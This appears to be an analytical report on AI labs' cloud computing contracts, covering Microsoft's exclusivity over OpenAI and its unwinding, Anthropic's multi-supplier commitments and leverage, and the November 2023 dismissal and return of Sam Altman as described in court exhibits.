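| Right of first refusal | Accepting another supplier's offer before the provider has had a chance to match it | Use the other supplier if the provider declines | Release from exclusive supply |
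| API exclusivity | Letting other clouds sell access to its models | Rent compute elsewhere, and sell to customers directly | A sales force, and a share of the revenue |
| Parity clause | Offering better models or earlier releases elsewhere | Sell through any cloud on equal terms | A place in its marketplace, and promotion |

Exclusive supply is dangerous for a lab whose need for computing power grows faster than its provider can build. If the provider runs short, the lab can't rent chips from another company, even if that company has some available.

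A right of first refusal removes that danger, but it can discourage other suppliers from bidding. Suppose Oracle spends months preparing an offer to OpenAI. Microsoft can match it whenever the contract looks profitable, so Oracle wins only the contracts that Microsoft doesn't want or lacks the capacity to serve. If Oracle decides not to bid, OpenAI never gets the lower price it could have used to bargain with Microsoft.

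API exclusivity affects the lab's customers rather than its suppliers. A bank that keeps its data on Amazon's cloud could not rent OpenAI's models there. It could buy access from Microsoft or directly from OpenAI, but the two companies said in February 2026 that Azure was the only cloud for either option.

Parity clauses can cover more than release dates. One provider in the FTC study sought equal treatment on models, features, prices, marketing and the commissions paid to salespeople. Its "core ask" was to receive new models and updates at the same time as the lab's own customers. In at least one partnership, the lab also could not reserve substantially better models for its own API. A lab usually wants customers to buy from it directly, and a clause like this takes away the most obvious way to attract them. FTC staff redacted the names, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI accepted such terms.

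### From cheap computing to exclusive supply

OpenAI's first cloud deals left it free to switch providers. In 2016 it ran its research on AWS, which gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to court documents GeekWire read. That August, Sam Altman told Elon Musk he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. Altman complained about Amazon's terms, especially the marketing it expected from OpenAI, and in November OpenAI announced that Azure would be its primary cloud.

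The following year, OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, wrote to Satya Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". He thought the publicity would help Azure, but he would not "take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI rented the computing power from Google instead.

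Microsoft's executives disliked being so easy to replace. In early 2018, Kevin Scott wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", or interchangeable chips. He also worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Azure as it left. Exclusive supply, which Microsoft obtained with its $1 billion investment in 2019, addressed both concerns. If Microsoft refused another request like the one for Dota 2, OpenAI could no longer take the request to Google.

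Moving to Azure also made it technically harder for OpenAI to leave. According to FTC staff, a note in OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still transferring software in December 2020, 17 months after the announcement. Microsoft announced a supercomputer that year for OpenAI's use alone. Promising exclusivity can help a lab get such a machine, because a provider has a much better reason to build something so specialised if the customer can't leave once it is finished.

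In January 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. Azure could not meet demand for ChatGPT, which was then two months old. Altman texted Nadella that OpenAI had 6 million daily users, the most it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

Exclusivity contributed to the shortage, but AI chips were also scarce on every major cloud in late 2023, so OpenAI might have found little to rent even if it had been free to use other providers. The restriction limited OpenAI more as other companies built data centres that it could have used. In October 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers.

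### First refusal, January 2025

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a joint venture to build AI infrastructure in the United States. Microsoft was a technology partner but, unlike Oracle, did not invest equity, according to Data Center Dynamics. The same day, Microsoft (2025) said that its exclusive right to supply new capacity to OpenAI had become a right of first refusal. Microsoft also said it had approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models".

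Microsoft gave up much less on sales. It told Data Center Dynamics that its exclusivity on OpenAI's APIs would continue through 2030. Prioritizing sales made sense for Microsoft because training a frontier model uses huge numbers of chips and brings a cloud provider no new customers, whereas companies that came to Azure for OpenAI's models might stay and buy other services. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to Azure, of undisclosed size.

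OpenAI soon used its new freedom for more than training. The Decoder reported that later in 2025 OpenAI added Google as a supplier for ChatGPT and its API in several countries, including the United States and Japan, alongside Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. It's unclear how Google could run the API while Microsoft had exclusive rights to it. Either Microsoft agreed to an exception, or its exclusivity at the time covered who could sell the API rather than whose servers ran it.

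### What the $250 billion replaced

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, in the agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure. In the same agreement, OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The companies did not announce how many years the purchase would cover.

A purchase commitment protects a cloud provider when demand is weak, while exclusivity is worth more to it when demand is strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI must spend at least $40 billion on Azure in a particular year. If OpenAI needs $60 billion of computing, Microsoft is guaranteed only $40 billion, but would have received the full $60 billion under exclusive supply. If OpenAI needs only $30 billion, Microsoft still receives $40 billion, but would have received $30 billion under exclusive supply. Microsoft therefore gave up some of the benefit of OpenAI's growth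 and passed some of the risk of a slump to OpenAI.

The size of the risk depends on terms that neither company has published. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on a tracker of computing contracts, reports that most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. If OpenAI can cheaply cancel or postpone its $250 billion of Azure purchases, that figure is closer to a forecast than a guarantee.

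Six days after the agreement closed, OpenAI committed to spend $38 billion on AWS over seven years. Its contract with Oracle, part of Stargate, is larger than the new Azure commitment, at about $300 billion by AIStockWire's count. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company had relied on a single provider three years earlier, and that using several gave it "resilience and, critically, compute certainty".

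The October agreement kept API exclusivity until AGI, but with new exceptions. OpenAI could sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud. It could release some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on any servers. It could also develop products with other companies. These joint products had to run on Azure if they counted as APIs, but any cloud could host the others.

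### Amazon's $50 billion and the dispute over memory

Amazon tested that distinction four months later. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company and OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its AWS contract. OpenAI promised to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. AWS would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to run teams of AI agents. The two companies would also build a "Stateful Runtime Environment", software for running agents on Amazon's Bedrock marketplace.

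The word "stateful" mattered because of Microsoft's contract. With a stateless API, GeekWire explains, an application sends a prompt, receives a response, and the connection ends. A stateful service keeps track of earlier work, so an agent can continue a project over several days. In a joint statement issued the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that Azure was the exclusive cloud for stateless APIs, including calls that resulted from OpenAI's work with Amazon, and that Frontier itself would stay on Azure.

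Less than three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI. Tanna (2026), in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, describes the dispute as being over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS when its contract required customers to reach its models through Azure. Microsoft's executives reportedly thought Amazon's approach was not feasible and would break the spirit of the contract, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper.

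A language model usually has no memory between requests, so the software around it saves the history and sends the relevant parts with each new prompt. An agent that works for three days may therefore make thousands of separate calls to the model, each of which closely resembles a stateless API call. If the contract applied to each call, Amazon's agents would have to contact Azure at every step, and Microsoft would be right to doubt that the product could work as planned. If the contract applied to the product as a whole, Amazon could run everything itself.

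*Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Amazon and OpenAI had openly said they were building a system that worked around Microsoft's contract. This does not mean that they had broken it, since companies often design products to stay just within a contract's terms. The evidence that Microsoft was ready to sue comes from unnamed people, who had a reason to make the threat sound serious while the companies were negotiating. In public, Microsoft said only that it was confident OpenAI would meet its obligations, according to Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026).

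Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have been expensive for OpenAI. Amazon had promised to invest $15 billion by the end of March, and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an undisclosed milestone or filed to go public. The promise of the $35 billion would expire at the end of 2028, and GeekWire found in Amazon's filings that it would also end if the two companies' collaboration agreement did. If a court had stopped the companies from launching their joint product, OpenAI might have lost the $35 billion as well as the sales.

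No court interpreted the contract. Microsoft did not sue, and on April 27 it agreed to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. By July 31 Amazon had invested the full $50 billion and owned about 5 percent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

### Why Microsoft let go

Microsoft's reasons for giving up rights in its OpenAI contracts are less well documented than what it received in return. In October 2025 it gave up its right of first refusal in an agreement that also brought it the $250 billion commitment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells.

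OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, which helps to explain the October price but not why Microsoft wanted to sell. If anything, the veto would have helped Microsoft keep its right of first refusal, so Microsoft presumably thought the right was worth less than what it could get for it.

The cost of building for one customer is the most convincing explanation for the change in January 2025. Microsoft had turned OpenAI down over cost in 2017, and it was short of AI capacity by 2024. One provider in the FTC study complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. Another document describes a provider turning away start-ups that needed chips for short periods. FTC staff did not identify either provider. A right of first refusal suits a supplier in this position because it can accept the orders it wants and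 leave the rest to Oracle. But Microsoft has not published a statement giving cost as its motive. It said it approved the extra capacity "to further support OpenAI".

By April 2026, OpenAI's alternatives had probably become more important. Amazon had money, chips and a product designed to avoid Microsoft's remaining exclusivity. If Microsoft had gone to court, it would have been suing a company in which it owned 27 percent, over a contract due to lapse at AGI anyway. By settling, it got something in return for a right that was becoming harder to enforce. The order of events supports this explanation, though no public document confirms it.

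Microsoft also had less need to be the only seller of OpenAI's models, because it was working with Anthropic too. David Berry, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, argued that Microsoft could now pick the best models to offer while reducing its exposure to OpenAI (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

Antitrust pressure is a plausible reason for Microsoft's changes to the terms, but it has the least direct evidence. In January 2025, the month Microsoft gave up exclusive supply, FTC staff warned that such terms could keep competing clouds from winning large customers and expanding. Berry's colleague Wes Miller, an outside analyst, thought the 2026 amendment "should help distract regulators" worried about lock-in. He was commenting on the amendment's effect, and nothing published shows that Microsoft changed any of these terms to satisfy a regulator.

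### What Azure's first place still requires

OpenAI started selling through Microsoft's competitors almost immediately. On April 28, the day after the amendment, OpenAI (2026) announced a limited preview of its models and its coding tool, Codex, on AWS. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that Oracle's customers could soon spend their existing cloud credits on its models. Google Cloud followed in October (Fried, 2026).

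Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", but the companies have not defined the phrase. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is too large for it to mean that OpenAI buys little from other providers. OpenAI also called Azure "primary" in 2016, a year before it rented Google's servers for Dota 2. The title may have some advertising value. FTC staff mention a partnership that gave the cloud company the right to be called the lab's primary provider, and they treat this as a form of brand association.

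OpenAI announced that its products will "ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support a capability that a product needs. Foley paraphrases the exception as Microsoft being unable or unwilling, but the published wording uses "and". The difference could matter if a product needed a feature Azure lacked. If either condition were enough, OpenAI could launch on AWS straight away. If both must hold, Microsoft could say that it chose to support the product and make OpenAI wait while it added the feature. The full contract may set a deadline for adding it, but the announcement doesn't.

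The announcement also gives no minimum head start, so a lead of one day might be enough. The first release on AWS is a poor guide to how long future leads will be. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, reached Bedrock about a week after its debut (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but Microsoft still had exclusive rights for most of that week. It is also unclear whether the promise covers Bedrock Managed Agents, a service Amazon sells under its own name and runs with OpenAI's models.

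Even a short head start for Microsoft limits what OpenAI can offer other clouds. Amazon or Google might offer cheaper chips in return for being the first cloud to sell a new model, but OpenAI can't accept unless the exception applies or Microsoft waives its right to go first.

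## Does using several suppliers make a lab independent?

OpenAI needed more than five years to get out of its promise to rent computing only from Microsoft. Anthropic has taken money and computing from both Amazon and Google since 2023 and has kept adding suppliers, so its contracts are the best available test of whether a lab can protect itself by using several suppliers. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, and that AWS was still Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner.

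### What Anthropic has promised

The early announcements gave round figures, such as over $100 billion in ten years for Amazon and $30 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing are more exact. Sean sets out the terms for the three cloud companies, and Zinner those for SpaceX:

| Supplier | Main chips | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
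| Google | TPU | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, or for any block of capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
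| Google and others | TPU | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Terms not public |

Anthropic's commitments to SpaceX grew quickly. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's prospectus described an agreement under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and which either company could end on 90 days' notice. Further deals made by October 2026 will raise the bill to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither company can cancel before January 2027 under one agreement, or before March 2027 under the other.

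Anthropic also has many smaller suppliers. It has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai over seven years, and it has signed a 20-year lease on a data-centre campus in Kentucky.

Estimates of the total vary because people count different things. Using the October filing, Forlini estimated between $542 billion and $567 billion, while Kahn included chip leases and estimated as much as $750 billion. Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 gives $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

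Anthropic owes only part of that unconditionally. An amendment filed a week earlier put the total at $895.4 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion of it could be cancelled or depended on a supplier first finding money, buildings or permits. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and lists no such contracts for any other buyer. OpenAI has not had to publish its terms, so this doesn't show that it is freer than Anthropic.

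### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter level for a year, it would take in about $68 billion, slightly less than it owes. It could easily cover the difference, since it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit before the listing. Later bills would be harder to cover, because Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in costs by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year after the first year. Its revenue would have to grow by more than 70 percent to match that, not counting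 what it pays staff.

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. He said the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth, so that it can pay its bills if demand disappoints. Anthropic signed most of these contracts after he spoke, so his statement doesn't show that they meet that standard.

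Ordering too little computing is also expensive. Demand for Claude's coding and office tools surprised Anthropic in 2026, and it scrambled to find more computing, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion, about half of its computing bill, on short-term capacity at prices significantly higher than those in its long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the short-term computing and on $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations.

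### What it costs to move

A purchase commitment makes it expensive to switch suppliers even when another one makes a better offer. Suppose a new supplier offers Anthropic capacity for 30 percent less than Google charges. Anthropic can save money by moving any work above the minimum it committed to buy from Google. But if it moves a dollar of work that counts towards the minimum, it pays the new supplier 70 cents and still owes Google the dollar, so it would lose money on the move at any price above zero.

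Sean calculates that the minimums average about $34 billion a year across the three cloud companies. Anthropic's entire computing bill was running at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter. The bill is growing fast, so the minimums will cover a smaller part of it if growth continues and a larger part if it stops.

The right to leave a supplier that doesn't fix a breach is of limited use when the supplier is merely slow or mediocre. Microsoft's contract deals with lateness better, because Anthropic can cancel a block of servers that never arrives and spend the money elsewhere. The right to cancel may prove useful, since Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Anthropic would still need substitutes, though, and might have to pay short-term prices for them.

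Moving a model to a different type of chip also takes engineering work. AI chips differ in how much memory they have, how they exchange data, and which software controls them. Engineers therefore have to rewrite the small programs that do most of the calculation, decide how to divide the model among the chips, and check that rounding differences have not made the answers worse. They repeat some of this work for each new generation of chips.

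Anthropic has already done much of the work needed to switch between suppliers. It built software that assigns jobs to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across its suppliers, and told investors that the software took "years of significant investment to build". There is no public estimate of how quickly Anthropic could move a large share of its computing, and the software doesn't help if the other suppliers have no free chips.

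The type of chip matters because only some types can be rented from several companies. If Anthropic tunes a model for Nvidia's chips, it can rent similar ones from Microsoft, SpaceX and dozens of smaller companies. If it tunes the model for Trainium, it depends on Amazon. Google's TPUs used to tie a customer to Google in the same way, but Anthropic now also gets them through other companies. A financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt has bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Google therefore has less power as a cloud provider, though Anthropic still relies on it to design the next generation of TPUs.

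Anthropic's work with Amazon on Trainium's design strengthens that tie. Suppose that work makes a Claude answer cost 80 cents on Trainium and a dollar on any other chip. Amazon could then raise its price by almost 25 percent before Anthropic would save money by leaving. Amazon takes a risk too, because a chip that suits Claude unusually well may suit other customers less. OpenAI's promise to use Trainium as well has reduced that risk by giving Amazon another very large buyer, though Anthropic's design work may still make its own computing cheaper.

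Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors' clouds. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies provide the buildings and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips. Rent on the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion. The plan lets Anthropic reserve buildings early and choose many of its chips later, when it knows more about what it needs.

Using several suppliers replaces some of a lab's dependence on the companies that rent it computing capacity with dependence on lenders. Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, but only to pay the rent on equipment that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. The interest rate is normally 9 percent, but it rises to 13 percent for loans made during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

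### Suppliers that sell competing models

A supplier usually loses money when a customer fails, but one that owns a competing business may gain from it. All four of Anthropic's largest suppliers own businesses that compete with it. SpaceX now includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. Techopedia describes Colossus, the Memphis computing site where Anthropic rents capacity, as part of Musk's race against rivals that include Anthropic.

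Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". They might do so without wanting to harm Anthropic. If Google has 100,000 new chips and its own Gemini team wants all of them, Google can decline to sell Anthropic more than the contract requires. The suppliers could also "gain insight" into Anthropic's operations. For example, a supplier that sees an unusually large chip reservation can guess that Anthropic is about to train a new model.

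A cloud company could lose money by taking servers away from a competing lab to weaken it. Suppose the company makes $2 billion a year in profit from renting servers to Anthropic, and that taking them back would cost Anthropic $10 billion in sales. If the cloud company keeps half of each sale as profit, it must win more than 40 percent of those lost sales to come out ahead. Many of Anthropic's customers would go to OpenAI or another lab instead. Amazon and Google would also reduce the value of their own shares in Anthropic.

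Refusing to rent servers to Anthropic is more profitable for the cloud company when only two or three developers have models good enough for a particular job, because a larger share of the customers Anthropic loses would then switch to the cloud company. The company also loses nothing by refusing if it can rent the servers to somebody else for the same price.

### When the supplier needs the customer

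A large bill can give a lab power over a cloud company, but only if the company would have trouble selling the capacity to anyone else and the lab can stop paying or buy elsewhere. A borrower who owes enough to threaten a bank has a similar kind of power, because the bank may have to lower the interest or wait for its money.

Microsoft booked $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter. According to Bishop, that was more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. But it was only 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, whereas close to half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025 went to Microsoft.

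Suppose a lab rents $10 billion of capacity a quarter and threatens to leave. During a shortage, the provider might rent 95 percent of that capacity to new customers at the same price and lose $500 million in quarterly revenue. During a glut, it might rent out half the capacity at half the price and lose $7.5 billion. The lab could demand a much larger concession during the glut, even though its contract and spending would be the same in both cases.

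A solvent lab cannot simply stop paying, because the supplier can enforce the purchase commitment in court. The lab's bargaining power therefore comes mainly from orders it has not yet placed. Microsoft wants OpenAI's next contract, for example, but OpenAI can give it to Oracle or Amazon.

A lab that runs out of money may get easier terms from a supplier that fears losing it as a customer, but this leverage is more useful for escaping existing commitments than for getting anything new. The lab would probably still need more servers, and the supplier could ask for a broader licence or a board seat in return for easing the terms.

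Anthropic's suppliers depend on it to very different degrees. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the average yearly value of its commitments with each supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300 percent |
| SpaceX | 63 percent |
| Akamai | 39 percent |
| Broadcom | 39 percent |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 percent |
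| Microsoft | 2.1 percent |
| Amazon | 1.5 percent |

The figure for Amazon understates what it has at stake. Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose far more as an investor than as a supplier, which gives it a reason to help in a crisis but not to charge less in normal times if Anthropic can afford the price.

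Anthropic has the most power over Nscale, a small cloud company that could hardly refuse its main customer anything. But Nscale is less able than Google to deliver what it has promised, and its contract requires only that Nscale use its "best efforts" to find the necessary financing. Lambda, another small supplier, will lose $34.9 billion of Anthropic's business if it doesn't secure a lease on a building. Anthropic can press such companies for low prices, but prices that are too low could leave them unable to borrow, and then Anthropic wouldn't get the servers.

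### Protected by several suppliers or bound to them all

A simple bargaining calculation supports the case for several suppliers. Suppose a lab earns 100 from its computing, and its suppliers would earn nothing from the servers without it. With one supplier, an equal split leaves the lab with 50. With four suppliers of equal size, losing one might cost the lab only 15, because it could drop the least profitable quarter of its work. Each supplier can claim half of that, or 7.5, so the four together get 30 and the lab keeps 70.

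If the lab needs all four suppliers at once, it is worse off than with one, because any of them could stop its work. An equal split among the five companies would leave the lab with only 20. Answering users' questions is closer to the first situation, because each request is small and can run on any suitable chips that are free. Training is harder to divide because a large run needs thousands of matching chips on a fast network. A lab that buys from four companies may therefore still depend on one of them until the run is finished.

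The best evidence for spreading orders across suppliers comes from 2026, when demand for Claude jumped. Anthropic's long-term suppliers couldn't provide enough capacity quickly, so it rented more from SpaceX at a high price. OpenAI couldn't do the same during ChatGPT's early shortage because its contract kept it on Azure.

Using several suppliers protects a lab much less when a problem affects all of them. In a general shortage, Anthropic cannot threaten to move from Amazon to Google if Google has no spare capacity to rent out. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues warn in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that when a few companies control an essential input, a local failure can spread through the whole industry. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the main processors for Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD systems, so a long interruption at its factories would affect every supplier in Anthropic's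 contracts.

If demand fell, having several contracts would also become a burden. Anthropic would owe minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at the same time, whether customers had left or it had chosen to hold back a model, while a lab with one exclusive supplier and no minimum could buy less. Amazon has some extra protection because, when the $6.2 billion of older notes it still holds falls due, it can choose to recover the debt by keeping money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

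The minimum payments constrain Anthropic more than the number of suppliers does. If it had signed the same $276.2 billion of commitments with Amazon alone, it would have had the same fixed bills and a weaker position in every negotiation. Buying from several suppliers reduces each one's leverage over Anthropic's next purchase, but not the amount Anthropic has already promised to pay.

SpaceX's contract has no such lock-in after its first few months, so it is the most flexible of the large agreements and the least secure. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, because the capacity is expensive and Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term computing with long-term supply. Losing Anthropic could hurt SpaceX, since one unnamed customer provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic.

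But SpaceX can give notice too. If it did so in January 2027, Anthropic would lose the capacity under the first agreement by early April. Anthropic expects to make nearly all its payments for the $213.8 billion of conditional or cancellable supply after September 2027, so much of that capacity would probably arrive too late to fill the gap. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with those companies for Anthropic's business. If he is right, some of the replacement capacity will arrive even later, and SpaceX will be able to ask for a higher price.

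## Who had power over OpenAI in November 2023?

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, the company rented all its computing from Microsoft and had taken $13 billion from it. The directors could legally dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft. By the night of November 21 they had agreed to bring him back, and three of the four who had voted against him were leaving the board.

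Most of what is known about the events of November 2023 comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which made executives' text messages public and put many of them on the witness stand in 2026. The messages are better evidence than the testimony, because the witnesses were speaking more than two years later and several had a lot at stake. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then changed sides, owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares when he testified, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

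### The dismissal

At the start of November 2023, the non-profit's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever were also senior executives of the company. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent. The non-profit controlled the for-profit business through a wholly owned management company, as the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains. Microsoft's veto did not cover the choice of chief executive. Microsoft had never used its early right to appoint a director, and the 2023 agreements omitted that right.

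The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal. They would lose no money if the company's value collapsed, so they were unusually hard to pressure.

The three independent directors needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever supplied it. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, he said it had not been feasible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he knew about them. Most of the memo's screenshots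 came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2026) reports that she described a pattern in his behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

The four directors signed Sam Altman's termination on November 16, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). That night they told Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive. GeekWire found in the court exhibits that she called Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott at Microsoft the next day, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Toner testified that the board had not asked Microsoft, or any other investor or customer, for its opinion (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

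The board had removed Brockman as a director but wanted him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, as did head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers.

### Two rescue plans

Over the weekend, the board looked for new leaders at Anthropic. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever opposed the merger, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The merger would have given the board an experienced chief executive and a second team of researchers, but OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's servers.

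Microsoft prepared its own plan. On Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he passed on a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, saying that Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary, he wrote, and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

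Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, as Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. The money would cover the employees' pay and match their unvested equity, the shares they would receive only if they stayed at OpenAI long enough. The total was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and came to about $32 million for each of the lab's 770 employees.

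Altman and the board were still negotiating on Sunday. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to a "configuration", apparently a new board. He said he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it would not work and that they needed to prepare for "plan b". If Altman's account is accurate, Nadella was involved in the negotiations two days before Microsoft's executives discussed possible directors by text.

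The board then replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Murati told Altman she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". Late that night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. He later said this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse if they had all gone to a competitor.

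### The employees' letter

On Monday, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces in full. They demanded that the board appoint two new independent directors, that every current director then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, the signers wrote, they might move to the new Microsoft subsidiary, and Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees".

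Nearly 500 people had signed the letter when Neowin published it. By the end of the day, the total was 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

In their letter, the employees said they would leave "imminently" if the board refused, but also that they "may choose" to go, so the letter did not commit anyone to resigning. Signing it was much easier than resigning, and how many would have left is unknown.

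After Sutskever switched to supporting Altman, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him three to one, and neither the employees nor Microsoft could vote to remove them. Early on Monday, Murati told Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", but that night the three directors were still refusing to resign.

### Microsoft's opinions of the new directors

By Tuesday, Altman was discussing a new board with Shear and the remaining directors. He also asked Nadella, Scott and Smith what they thought of possible members. The court first released their messages with the names blacked out, and GeekWire later reported most of the names from a fuller version:

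| Person | What Microsoft's executives said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Scott gave a "strong, strong no", and Nadella objected too | Not appointed |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, but Nadella objected | Not appointed |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him "too risky" | Appointed |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Appointed in March 2024 |
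| Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore, media executives | Smith recommended both | Not appointed |

Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. This commercial reason did not necessarily match OpenAI's interests, because a director who knew Google's cloud business well might have helped OpenAI find a second supplier.

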